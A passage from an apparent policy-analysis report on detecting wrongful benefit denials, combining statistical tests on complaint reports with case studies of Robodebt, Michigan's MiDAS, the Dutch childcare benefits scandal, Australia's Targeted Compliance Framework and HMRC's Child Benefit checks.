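If the administrator assumes that *c* is at most *b*, then *p* > β*p*₀ implies that RR is greater than β/*b*. In the rural example, if *b* is 1.2, rural applicants suffer wrongful denials at least 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 times as often as average. The administrator can't tell from the reports alone whether *b* is right.

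With stronger assumptions, the administrator can estimate how common the harm is within the group. Let *r* be the rate at which harmed members report, and *f* the rate at which unharmed members do, each divided by the whole population's reporting rate. If *r* is greater than *f*, the share of the group harmed is at least (β − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). For example, if β = 1.5, *r* = 2 and *f* = 1, at least half the group was harmed.

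This method finds differences between groups, so a fault that affects every group equally won't raise an alarm. The groups don't have to be demographic, though. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, and the administrator of a database of denials could group people by the reason the agency gave. An unusual number of reports from people refused over a tax record could then point to a fault in the tax data. The administrator would still need to know how many refusals cited tax records, and the agency may have to supply that figure.

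### Trials on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), an American database of suspected side effects. They used reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2 and α at 10%, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected.

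The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, although they note that case studies had drawn attention to this side effect by early 2021. Myocarditis is also a diagnosis, so a patient or doctor knows that something is wrong, while someone who is wrongly refused a grant may not realize it.

In their second trial, Dai and colleagues used 2019 mortgage applications to three of the largest American lenders. An investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, had found racial disparities in that year's loan approvals even among applicants with similar finances. The researchers counted a rejection as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. These rejections weren't wrongful denials in the strict sense, because a healthy ratio doesn't entitle anyone to a loan.

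There were no reports from rejected applicants, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy finances reported, but only 10% of those with the weakest finances did. In the second, every rejected applicant reported. The third reversed the percentages of the first. The table gives the betting test's average results for 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

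| β | Who reports most | Reports before first alarm | Harm in first group flagged, relative to average |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1.2 | Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| 1.2 | Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 |
| 1.2 | Applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.8 | Applicants with healthy finances | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| 1.8 | Everyone equally | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| 1.8 | Applicants with weak finances | 4,629 | 1.76 |

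The test found groups with well above average harm even when most reports came from people with weak finances. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed at least elevenfold. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which doesn't invalidate the test. Even at 1.2, 79 reports, the number of South African affidavits, would usually have been too few for the betting test.

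In all three simulations, how likely someone was to report depended only on their finances, not on their race, sex or age. The trial therefore doesn't show how well the method works when one group is less willing to report than others in the same financial position.

### Who collects the reports

Drug regulators already run public databases of this kind. The UK's Yellow Card scheme receives more than 20,000 reports of suspected side effects a year. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024) applies sequential tests to the scheme's records on about 2,800 drugs. With so many tests, an administrator may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than try to avoid any false alarms at all.

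Reports of wrongful denials are more scattered. Legal aid lawyers often have the most detailed ones, because they can go through the papers and check the client's account, as Curtis Amos's lawyers did. To find a pattern, they need to record the cause of each denial consistently, get clients' permission to share it, and have enough money to work on more than urgent cases. Even then, they learn only about people who reach a lawyer.

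An ombudsman can usually demand internal records that a campaign group can't get. That power is most useful if the ombudsman can open an investigation after a few similar complaints and doesn't have to accept the agency's definition of an error. Australia's acting ombudsman accepted the department's definition in the Robodebt case.

A news story can reach people who didn't know that others had the same problem. Daily Maverick (2024) covered the grant case through the stories of ten people from two South African communities, and journalists also helped to expose the British child benefit errors. Reporters need people who are willing to talk publicly, and documents to check what they say. They also need something new to report, so later cases of the same problem may not get a story. Incident databases that rely on the news can miss people for the same reasons.

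Online groups can spot patterns much faster, because members can post their refusal letters the day they arrive and notice identical wording. Campaigners against Robodebt gathered people's accounts online. Someone has to remove duplicates, protect personal details and ask each person for the date and stated reason, or the posts will be hard to count. These groups also miss people who couldn't apply for a grant because they can't get online.

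### When the worst-off report least

People who are ill, isolated or unable to read a refusal letter are less likely to report a wrongful denial through any channel, and they may also be more likely to be wrongly denied. Twala found that most people poor enough to qualify for the South African grant don't have smartphones or access to computers and the internet. The people who lost their ration cards in Jharkhand tended to be poorer than other cardholders.

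Under-reporting can hide a large disparity. Suppose that rural applicants, who make up 20% of applicants in the earlier example, are wrongfully denied at three times the average rate but send only half as many reports per denial. Their share of reports will be 20% × 3 × 0.5 = 30%, which is just low enough to satisfy H₀, so the test will almost certainly never flag them. If they send only a third as many, their share of reports will be 20%, the same as their share of applicants.

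An administrator shouldn't take the lack of an alarm as evidence that a group is doing well. An alarm is more informative, because if a group that rarely reports harm is still over-represented in the reports, the difference in harm must be even larger than it appears from them.

One remedy is to seek out the people affected. The South African government told the appeal court that it had set up self-help kiosks, call centres and community outreach. Those services help people apply, but campaigners could collect reports similarly, for example by sending volunteers to clinics and food banks. If volunteers spend a month in one township, its share of reports will rise even if the error rate there is the same as elsewhere, so the administrator should record how each report came in and analyse the outreach reports separately. Better still, volunteers could visit randomly chosen households and ask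 everyone the same questions to estimate how common the problem is.

Another remedy is to let other people report on someone's behalf. VAERS combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. A doctor could similarly report that a patient had stopped taking her medicine after losing her insurance, and a caseworker could report that a client's letters kept going to an old address. They would need the person's consent, and caseworkers would need protection if they reported their own employer. Some cases would still go unreported, as most adverse drug reactions do even though doctors can report them.

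Using two channels also makes it possible to estimate the total number of cases, including those both have missed. Suppose a legal clinic lists 200 wrongful denials and hospital social workers list 150, with 15 people on both lists. The clinic has found 15 of the social workers' 150 cases, or 10%. If it has also found 10% of all cases, there are about 2,000.

This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Someone who is confident enough to see a lawyer may also be more likely to talk to a social worker. The two lists will then overlap more than they would by chance, and the true total will be higher than 2,000. The estimate also leaves out people whom neither channel could reach. If an area has thousands of refusals and almost no reports, the best next step is to send interviewers there to recheck a random sample of the refusals.

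## How long the welfare failures lasted and what exposed them

Interviewing people who were refused can reveal a fault that an agency hasn't noticed, but it helps less if the agency already knows about the fault and carries on. Four well-documented welfare failures, one in the Netherlands, one in Michigan and two in Australia, include examples of both situations. People still disagree about whether the warning signs were missing or officials ignored them.

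The detection delay alone can't settle this, because it includes both the time before anyone noticed the fault and the time officials took to respond. Better monitoring can help people notice a fault sooner, but may do little to speed up the response.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit that covers between a third and 96% of their childcare costs, depending on income. They pay the rest. For years, the tax administration reclaimed the whole year's benefit from parents who couldn't show that they had paid their full share. It could do the same over a missing signature or an unreported change in income.

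Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and she receives €10,000 in benefit, but she can document only €1,800 of her own €2,000 share. Her documented costs are then €11,800. If the benefit covers five-sixths of that, she was entitled to €9,833 and should repay €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have had to repay the full €10,000.

The search for fraud intensified in 2013, after journalists revealed that a gang had used Bulgarian migrants to exploit Dutch allowances. The tax administration set up a team to investigate childminding agencies. It often treated an agency's clients as a group, assuming without any supporting data that 80% were fraudsters and 20% innocent. The administration also used a risk model that scored benefit applications and sent those with the highest scores to an official for checking. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, a practice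 the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020.

In April 2014, officials classified 317 clients of Dadim, an agency in Eindhoven, as fraudsters. Almost all of them had dual citizenship. In 2012 a judge had found no fraud at the agency, and in November 2013 visits to sixteen of its childminders had produced no evidence of fraud.

Politicians knew about the harsh recoveries well before that. In November 2010 the House of Representatives asked the government to reclaim money from fraudulent agencies, not from parents who had acted in good faith. The social affairs minister replied that the law didn't allow it.

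Later warnings came from inside the administration. An employee who handled parents' objections between 2014 and 2016 says he told his supervisor several times that the administration was treating them unfairly and without a sound legal basis. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, wrote in a memo that the administration had acted reprehensibly. Neither warning changed the policy, and the public learned of the memo only in October 2020. The National Ombudsman reached a view similar to Palmen's in August 2017, in a highly critical report on 232 of the Dadim parents that recommended compensation.

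The courts made it easier for officials to keep demanding full repayment. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, held for years that the law required it, so parents who appealed on this point lost. Anyone who judged the system by its overturn rate would have concluded that it was working well. In October 2019 the council reversed its position and held that the tax administration could consider in each case whether full repayment was proportionate.

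A random recheck in 2016 would have had the same problem, because reviewers who followed the council's earlier rulings would have approved a demand for €10,000 over a missing €200. It would have worked better on the fraud accusations, since interviewing a hundred randomly chosen parents could have tested the 80% assumption within weeks. Officials eventually referred about 200 of the people they had labelled as fraudsters to prosecutors, which led to 15 convictions and eight settlements.

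The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw brought the case to national attention in September 2018. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, apologised to the Dadim parents in June 2019. That August, the Socialist Party, which had opened a hotline, gave him a dossier based on 280 complaints. In March 2020 an official committee concluded that the administration had treated other parents with the same "institutional bias". The government resigned in January 2021. Officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019, according to an early estimate. The number of recognised victims later passed 35,000.

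### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud without human involvement.

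Some of the discrepancies arose because the software could spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits for seven would then appear to have earned wages while claiming.

People whom MiDAS accused of fraud faced repayment of the disputed sum, interest, and a penalty of up to four times that sum. The agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation when it did. In April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. By September the agency had stopped making fully automated fraud findings. It is less clear when anyone inside the agency first raised concerns.

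In December 2016 the agency disclosed that it had reviewed 22,427 findings made without human involvement and found 20,965 of them wrong, which is the 93% that Gilman reports. A larger review in 2017 found errors in 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings and in 44% of another 22,589 made with some human involvement, which works out to about 44,000 false findings in total. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

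Adding an official may not be enough to fix an automated system, since 44% of the accusations were still false when an official was involved. Human involvement may have reduced the errors, although the cases with and without it could have differed in other ways.

The agency stopped the automated findings about five months after the federal lawsuit, which was quick compared with the Dutch tax administration. But it took another fifteen months to disclose how many were wrong, and the people it had accused waited for refunds in the meantime.

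### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar shortcut nationwide. Unemployment benefit depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but tax office records showed her income for the year. The Department of Human Services divided the annual figure into equal fortnightly amounts and compared them with the earnings she had reported.

For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefit for the second half. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

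| Fortnights | Actual earnings | Benefit paid | Averaged earnings | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 13 | A$2,000 | None claimed | A$1,000 | None claimed |
| 14 to 26 | A$0 | A$550 | A$1,000 | A$100 |

Averaged earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight make her appear to be A$900 over the limit and overpaid by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850, but she reported her earnings correctly every time and owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone whose income stays the same all year, but people on unemployment benefit are especially likely to have gained or lost work.

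In December 2014, a government lawyer advised officials that debts calculated by averaging would not comply with social security law, but the department started a pilot of the Robodebt scheme in April 2015. According to the public inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019.

Some people challenged their debts and won. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal heard social security cases in two stages, and it published decisions only from the second. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who heard first-stage cases, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. He and other members ruled the same way in other cases. The department could have appealed, and a second-stage decision would have been public and might have settled the question for everyone. Instead it accepted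 each loss, corrected that person's debt and went on averaging other people's incomes.

A claimant's lawyer therefore had no easy way to find the rulings that would have helped her client, although the department had all of them. Appeals produced early, clear explanations of a systemic error, as advocates of contestability hope they will, but nobody outside the department could use them to force a change. The Royal Commission counts the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the lawyers involved among the checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing.

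In early 2019, Victoria Legal Aid helped Madeleine Masterton to sue in the Federal Court, but the government reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule on how it was calculated. The organisation then brought another case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income, and days later it conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful. The Federal Court later put the total demanded from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more.

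On June 23, 2026, Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further Robodebt settlement of A$548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that A$475 million of it will go to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The settlement is in addition to an earlier A$112 million agreement, which did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered.

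### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, takes payments away from jobseekers who don't carry out tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Private companies known as providers set most people's tasks and record their failures. A person who misses tasks without a valid reason collects demerits. After five, officials at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, assess whether she can do what her plan requires. If they decide she can, she enters the Penalty Zone, where a first failure costs her one week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. A third ends her payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

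The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the effect of a one-word change to this law. Until April 2022, the law provided that an official "must" impose the penalty after finding that a person had no reasonable excuse for persistent failures. Parliament replaced "must" with "may", and the official then also had to consider whether losing the payment was an appropriate response, for example if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

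The software stayed the same. As soon as an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse for a third failure, the software cancelled that person's payment without anyone considering whether it should. This happened to 964 people between April 8, 2022 and July 4, 2024.

Not all of these unlawful cancellations were necessarily wrongful denials, because an official who considered the circumstances might still have cancelled some of the payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the framework, reviewed the cases. By December 1, 2025, it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the people affected (68%), according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The average compensation was about A$1,440, roughly the four weeks of benefit that a person loses when a payment is cancelled.

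#### Checks that tested the wrong thing

In April 2021, a year before the new law took effect, Services Australia came close to preventing the error. Its staff asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean in practice, and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not to change them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. Within DEWR, the policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording implied.

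Once the law was in force, neither agency's quality checks found the problem. DEWR tested its software against business rules but could not show the ombudsman that these tests also checked compliance with the law. Services Australia's quality checkers were supposed to confirm that legislation supported each decision, but they assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful. Another team investigated cases where a customer had come to serious harm, but it looked for signs of poor administration, and a cancellation that followed the usual procedure showed none.

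A random recheck could have failed in the same way. Even if it had drawn all 964 cases, reviewers following the agencies' own procedures would have looked for a reasonable excuse, found none, and approved the cancellations. To find the error, someone had to reread the statute. An outside auditor is more likely to reread it because she hasn't spent years working from the agency's manual.

#### Ten months between finding and pausing

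External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on a separate issue. Although the Robodebt Royal Commission had published its report only two months earlier, DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. It received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on July 4, almost ten months after the lawyers had raised the matter, and made no public announcement.

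The ombudsman thinks DEWR knew enough by March to act without delay, but does not say it should have stopped in September, when the lawyers had identified only a risk. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 came after the lawyers' first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice.

DEWR told the ombudsman about the problem in late November 2024. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, complained to the ombudsman in December, after news of about 1,000 possibly illegal cancellations. ACOSS (2025) says it had been warning ministers about the framework since 2018. Those warnings were well founded, but they concerned the harm done by the whole scheme, so an official who took them seriously in 2022 would still have had to discover that the software was skipping a step.

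The framework had several other faults. The dates for each show that a long search doesn't necessarily mean a slow response, or the reverse.

| Fault | Began | Found | Fixed or paused | Time to find | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| People stayed in the Penalty Zone too long | July 2018 | April 2020 | August to September 2023 | 21 months | 40 months |
| People entered the Penalty Zone before their assessment was complete | July 2018 | May 2024 | June 2024 | 70 months | About 1 month |
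| Payments ended without the decision the law required | April 2022 | September 2023 | July 2024 | 17 months | Almost 10 months |
| Payments ended about two days early | December 2020 | September 2024 | September 2024 | 45 months | Less than 1 month |

DEWR's IT staff knew for more than three years that the software was keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long. This fault and a related one affected 1,165 people, and the eventual repair created a new error that imposed 99 incorrect penalties. More testing in 2021 would not have helped those people much, because DEWR had already found the original fault. More testing could have helped the 88 people who entered the zone too early, since DEWR fixed that fault soon after finding it.

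#### Payments that ended two days early

The fault that ended payments early may have affected far more people than the others. A jobseeker whose payment is suspended receives a notice saying what she must do to restart it, and by law the payment cannot end until four weeks after that notice. The software counted the four weeks from an earlier notice about her original failure, which gave her about two days less. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* traces the premature cancellations back to December 7, 2020.

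In discussing these cancellations, the Commonwealth Ombudsman cites an analysis reported by The Guardian that found more than 300,000 people had lost payments illegally. Probably fewer people went without money they were due, because many may have found work or stopped qualifying for another reason, and others may not have responded even with two more days. Working out the number would require evidence about what each person would have done. The error was also very hard for jobseekers to spot, because they would have had to compare the dates of two notices and know which one the law used.

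Pausing the cancellations didn't protect everyone either. Another 45 people lost their payments through the software after DEWR had decided to stop it.

#### The second report and the 2026 restart

The ombudsman's second report shows that the agencies had evidence of poor decisions earlier in the process. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone. It rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the jobseekers. Some had been ill, some had confused one appointment with another, and some had done what the provider asked.

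This 27% is more informative than the overturn rates that insurers publish, because Services Australia checked failures before it imposed a penalty, so people didn't have to appeal to be counted. But the ombudsman could not establish what DEWR did with the figure. The figure also would not have exposed the missing step in the cancellations, because officials asked only whether the person had an excuse.

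The people most exposed to the unlawful cancellations were poorly placed to report them. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. At least 24% of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or difficulty with reading. The ombudsman also found that the agencies' information about complaints and reviews was unclear.

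In a separate review in June 2025, Deloitte, the consultancy that built Tennessee's eligibility system, concluded that it could give no assurance about the integrity of decisions made by the framework's software. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), DEWR promised to put human decision-makers in charge of reducing and cancelling payments, and to have them consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness.

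DEWR is restarting the paused powers in stages. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), DEWR's secretary, committed to resuming each power only after he was satisfied that the process was lawful. On October 26, 2026, DEWR resumed cancelling the payments of people who don't reconnect within four weeks, which the software had been doing too early. It also resumed suspending people who refuse work. The cancellations for persistent failures should return in early 2027, once the human safeguards are in place.

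Welfare organisations opposed the restart. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objected that DEWR had left important questions unanswered. The centre said more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under these rules in one year before the pause. At that volume, an error in 1% of cases would wrongly cut off about 800 people a year. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports the department's reply that it was making the necessary computer changes and improving guidance and training. Rechecking some of the new cancellations, counting the four weeks from the correct notice, would test that reply.

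### Signals that officials had, and signals that nobody had

The table compares how long each failure lasted. Its entry for the Targeted Compliance Framework covers only the 964 people whose payments ended without the required decision.

| Case | First harm | First clear warning | Practice ended | Operator acknowledged it | Detection delay | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2005 | November 2010 | October 2019 | June 2019 to March 2020 | About 14 years | Ombudsman, journalists, politicians |
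| MiDAS | October 2013 | April 2015 | By September 2015 | December 2016 | 3 years 2 months | Claimants and their lawyers |
| Robodebt | April 2015 | December 2014 | November 2019 | November 2019 | 4 years 7 months | Claimants, campaigners, journalists, legal aid lawyers |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | April 2022 | September 2023 | July 2024 | December 2024 | 2 years 8 months | Lawyers advising on another issue |

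The Dutch failure lasted about 14 years if counted from the start of the all-or-nothing recoveries, but about five if counted from 2014, when officials accused the Dadim parents.

In the two largest cases, most of the delay came after a warning. A lawyer had identified the defect in Robodebt before the pilot began. Dutch politicians objected to the recoveries about five years after they started, and the practice lasted nearly nine more years. In Michigan, by contrast, the automated findings ran for eighteen months before the federal lawsuit and ended five months after it. The Australian cancellations ran for seventeen months before anyone noticed the missing step and for almost ten months afterwards.

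Warnings can seem clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Staff in large agencies often raise concerns, and officials can't stop a programme each time. Dutch officials could also say that the country's highest administrative court agreed with them about repayment until 2019. That defence doesn't cover the false accusations of fraud, and it is even weaker for Robodebt, because the Australian department could have tested its legal position by appealing one of the rulings it lost. Its decision not to appeal prolonged the uncertainty for more than two years.

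Better statistics would have had a limited effect on either case, because officials in both countries believed, or at least maintained, that the law allowed what they were doing. An error rate based on their reading would have looked low. An independent recheck could still have shown how many people would have owed nothing under a different reading. A court or parliament would then have had to choose between the two readings.

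The agency's routine quality checks did not expose the main fault in any of the four cases, though DEWR's regular assurance work did find the new error that its own repair had introduced. Such checks seem better at detecting software that departs from its specification than at detecting errors in the specification itself.

### Why a quiet refusal could last longer

The Dutch, Michigan and Robodebt cases mostly involved demands for money, which people notice. A woman billed A$5,850 knows she has a problem, and a debt collector may keep reminding her. She has a strong reason to find a lawyer, or to join others online, as Robodebt's critics did.

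A refused applicant loses no existing payment and may never hear from the agency again after one letter. These three cases are therefore weak guides to how long a wrongful refusal can go undetected. A failure that sent bills to hundreds of thousands of people continued for more than four years, so it would be unwise to assume that a wrongful refusal would be discovered sooner.

The Australian cancellations are somewhat closer to a quiet refusal. People could see their payments had stopped, but not that an official had skipped part of the decision or that the software had counted from the wrong date. The premature cancellations went unnoticed for almost four years. Refusals of South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant are even closer to a quiet refusal. The government was still defending its automated checks in court six years after the grant began.

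These examples also include only faults that somebody eventually found, which can make the average delay look too short. Suppose ten faults begin in the same year, and five are found after four years and the other five after twenty. A researcher who looks back after ten years will know about only the first five and will calculate an average delay of four years, when the true average is twelve.

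## Who should have to prove entitlement

Some wrongful denials stay hidden because the agency has recorded them as correct. This happens easily when claimants bear the burden of proof and an unanswered letter is enough to end a payment. If a mother who is entitled to the payment doesn't open the letter, the agency stops her money and closes her case as ineligible. It then counts the closure as a success for the check that flagged her.

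Suppose an agency suspects 1,000 families of having moved abroad, and half of them have. It writes to all 1,000 and stops paying anyone who doesn't reply. Its staff judge every reply correctly, so all 500 emigrant families lose the benefit, as they should. But some of the 500 families who never left also lose it, because they don't reply. The table assumes that 10% of these 500 fail to return a short form and 30% fail to return a long one.

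| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emigrant families recorded as ineligible | 500 | 500 |
| Resident families recorded as ineligible | 50 | 150 |
| Recorded success rate | 55% | 65% |

The long form wrongly ends three times as many payments, but a manager who saw only the success rate would choose it because it makes the check look more accurate.

### Who holds the facts

Officials who run fraud checks have good reasons to put the burden of proof on claimants. A parent knows where she lives, and the agency may not. HMRC, the UK tax authority, can award Child Benefit for a newborn and have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's National Audit Office. HMRC therefore relies on parents to report a move abroad. It estimates that it lost £270 million to fraud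 and error in Child Benefit in 2024-25, or 2% of spending, and unreported moves are among the main causes. Each week that a wrongful payment continues adds to the loss, and money paid to someone who has left the country may be hard to get back.

Not replying is also evidence that a family has emigrated, since emigrants are less likely to receive a letter or answer it. Suppose 90% of the emigrant families in the example, or 450, don't reply. With the short form, 450 of the 500 families that don't reply have emigrated, or 90%. With the long form, it is 450 of 600, or 75%.

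Whether 75% is enough depends on the harm each mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a silent family has left, and suppose that withholding a pound from an entitled family does *k* times as much harm as paying a pound to a family that has left. Stopping the payment then does less harm on average only if

*p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

If *k* is 4, officials should be more than 80% sure that a person isn't entitled before they stop paying. A missing reply would meet that standard with the short form but not with the long one. An agency can't make this comparison unless it knows how often entitled people fail to reply.

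Critics of these checks point out that entitled people have many reasons not to reply. Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, got a letter saying she had moved to Spain. She had never been there and had no passport, so she took the letter for a scam and ignored it until her payment stopped, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud*. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that advice groups told HMRC a month to reply was tight because its letters can take weeks to arrive. A form that asked for medical records and bank statements frightened other parents.

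Critics also argue that the state often holds better evidence than the claimant. HMRC collects income tax through employers, so it already had payroll records for thousands of the parents it asked to prove they lived in Britain. Robodebt similarly left Australians to disprove debts the department had never established.

HMRC's best reply is that the alternative, asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility regularly, could be worse. It says that travel data let it contact fewer than 2% of them instead. Tennessee's Medicaid renewals, in which Jackson Turner lost his cover after a packet went unanswered, suggest that regular reconfirmation would also produce wrongful denials. That is a reason to choose carefully whom to ask, but it doesn't settle what should happen when those people don't answer.

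### Flight records and Child Benefit

HMRC began its checks by sending claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with the passenger details that airlines submit before departure, then returned the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

Airlines submit these details before anyone boards, so the data include people who never travelled. One woman had cancelled a trip to Norway because the wedding she was going to was called off, and another was in intensive care with sepsis when her flight left. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish residency by themselves and should be used only to start an enquiry.

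In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC tested the method on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked payroll records and dropped cases that showed signs of continuing UK employment. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining claimants and asked them for evidence.

HMRC expanded the checks in August 2025, before the experienced staff were available. It used temporary staff, decided the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It also wrote a much longer form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA), because some of them might still qualify under the Brexit Withdrawal Agreement. It did not test the form, which it believes went to most claimants. The period covered by the travel data also grew from one year to five, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout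 had begun.

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025 and restarted in March 2026 with different rules.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout | 2026 rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before any enquiry | Moved to the end, then a simpler check on all cases from late October | Before any enquiry |
| Form | 5 pages, 14 questions | 14 pages, 73 questions for EEA travel; 7 pages, 18 questions for other travel | 6 pages, 15 questions; longer follow-up form for some |
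| Suspension | At the start | At the start | After a month with no reply |
| If nobody replies | Payment ends | Payment ends after a month, later extended by four weeks | Payment ends after a second month |

The National Audit Office compared the results of the pilot and the 2025 rollout as they stood in April 2026.

| Outcome | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
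| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, 46% of the cases turned out to be eligible or passed the payroll check, compared with 59% in the rollout. The check cleared 527 people in the pilot before HMRC suspended their payments, but it cleared 5,327 in the rollout only after HMRC had suspended theirs. The National Audit Office says in its summary that HMRC suspended "over 8000" eligible claimants, but the total is more than 14,000 if it includes those the payroll check cleared.

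HMRC attributes the lower share of ineligible claimants in the rollout to a change in what it accepted as proof. From late October 2025, it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. If the share had stayed at the pilot's 54%, HMRC would have found about 3,800 more people ineligible. Other things had changed too, including the period covered by the travel data, so the phone calls may explain only part of the gap. To the extent that they do, either the pilot's stricter rules cut off people who qualified or the phone calls let through people who didn't. The outcome figures can't show which happened, because both rates depend on the standard of proof as well as on where people lived.

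### The people who never replied

HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply. The National Audit Office has no separate category for them, so "found ineligible" covers them as well as people who admitted leaving and people whose evidence didn't satisfy staff.

At a parliamentary hearing on January 13, 2026, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, said that 5,600 enquiries were still open because the customer had not responded to phone calls, letters "or anything" and so "is deemed to have left the country" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). This is the closest thing to a count of the people who did not reply. In February an MP asked what had happened to these cases. The minister responsible gave no outcomes and said HMRC was still checking its data (Tomlinson, *Child Benefit*, 2026).

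Marks told the hearing that 17,048 people, or 71%, had been confirmed as eligible by the end of December. In September, Marks (2026) sent the committee corrected figures, which put that number at 12,800 and the number of open cases at 10,000.

| End of month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
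| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 (to July 27) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

In January and February, the number of people found ineligible rose by 8,600 and the number found eligible by only 900. HMRC found the claimant ineligible in about 90% of the cases it closed in those two months, compared with about 8% of those it closed earlier. This is probably because it began closing the cases of people who had missed the extended deadline. Some of the 8,600 may have replied and admitted that they had left, or sent weak evidence that took time to assess. But this pattern and Marks's testimony together suggest that most of the people HMRC found ineligible never replied.

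After December, the number of people confirmed as eligible rose by 1,600, and nearly all of them must have come from the 10,000 cases still open at the end of the year. So about one in six of the people with open cases proved to be eligible, and these families waited at least two months for HMRC to confirm their claims. Some of them may have contacted HMRC before the end of the year, so this figure doesn't measure how often people who hadn't replied were eligible. It does show that an open case was poor proof of emigration.

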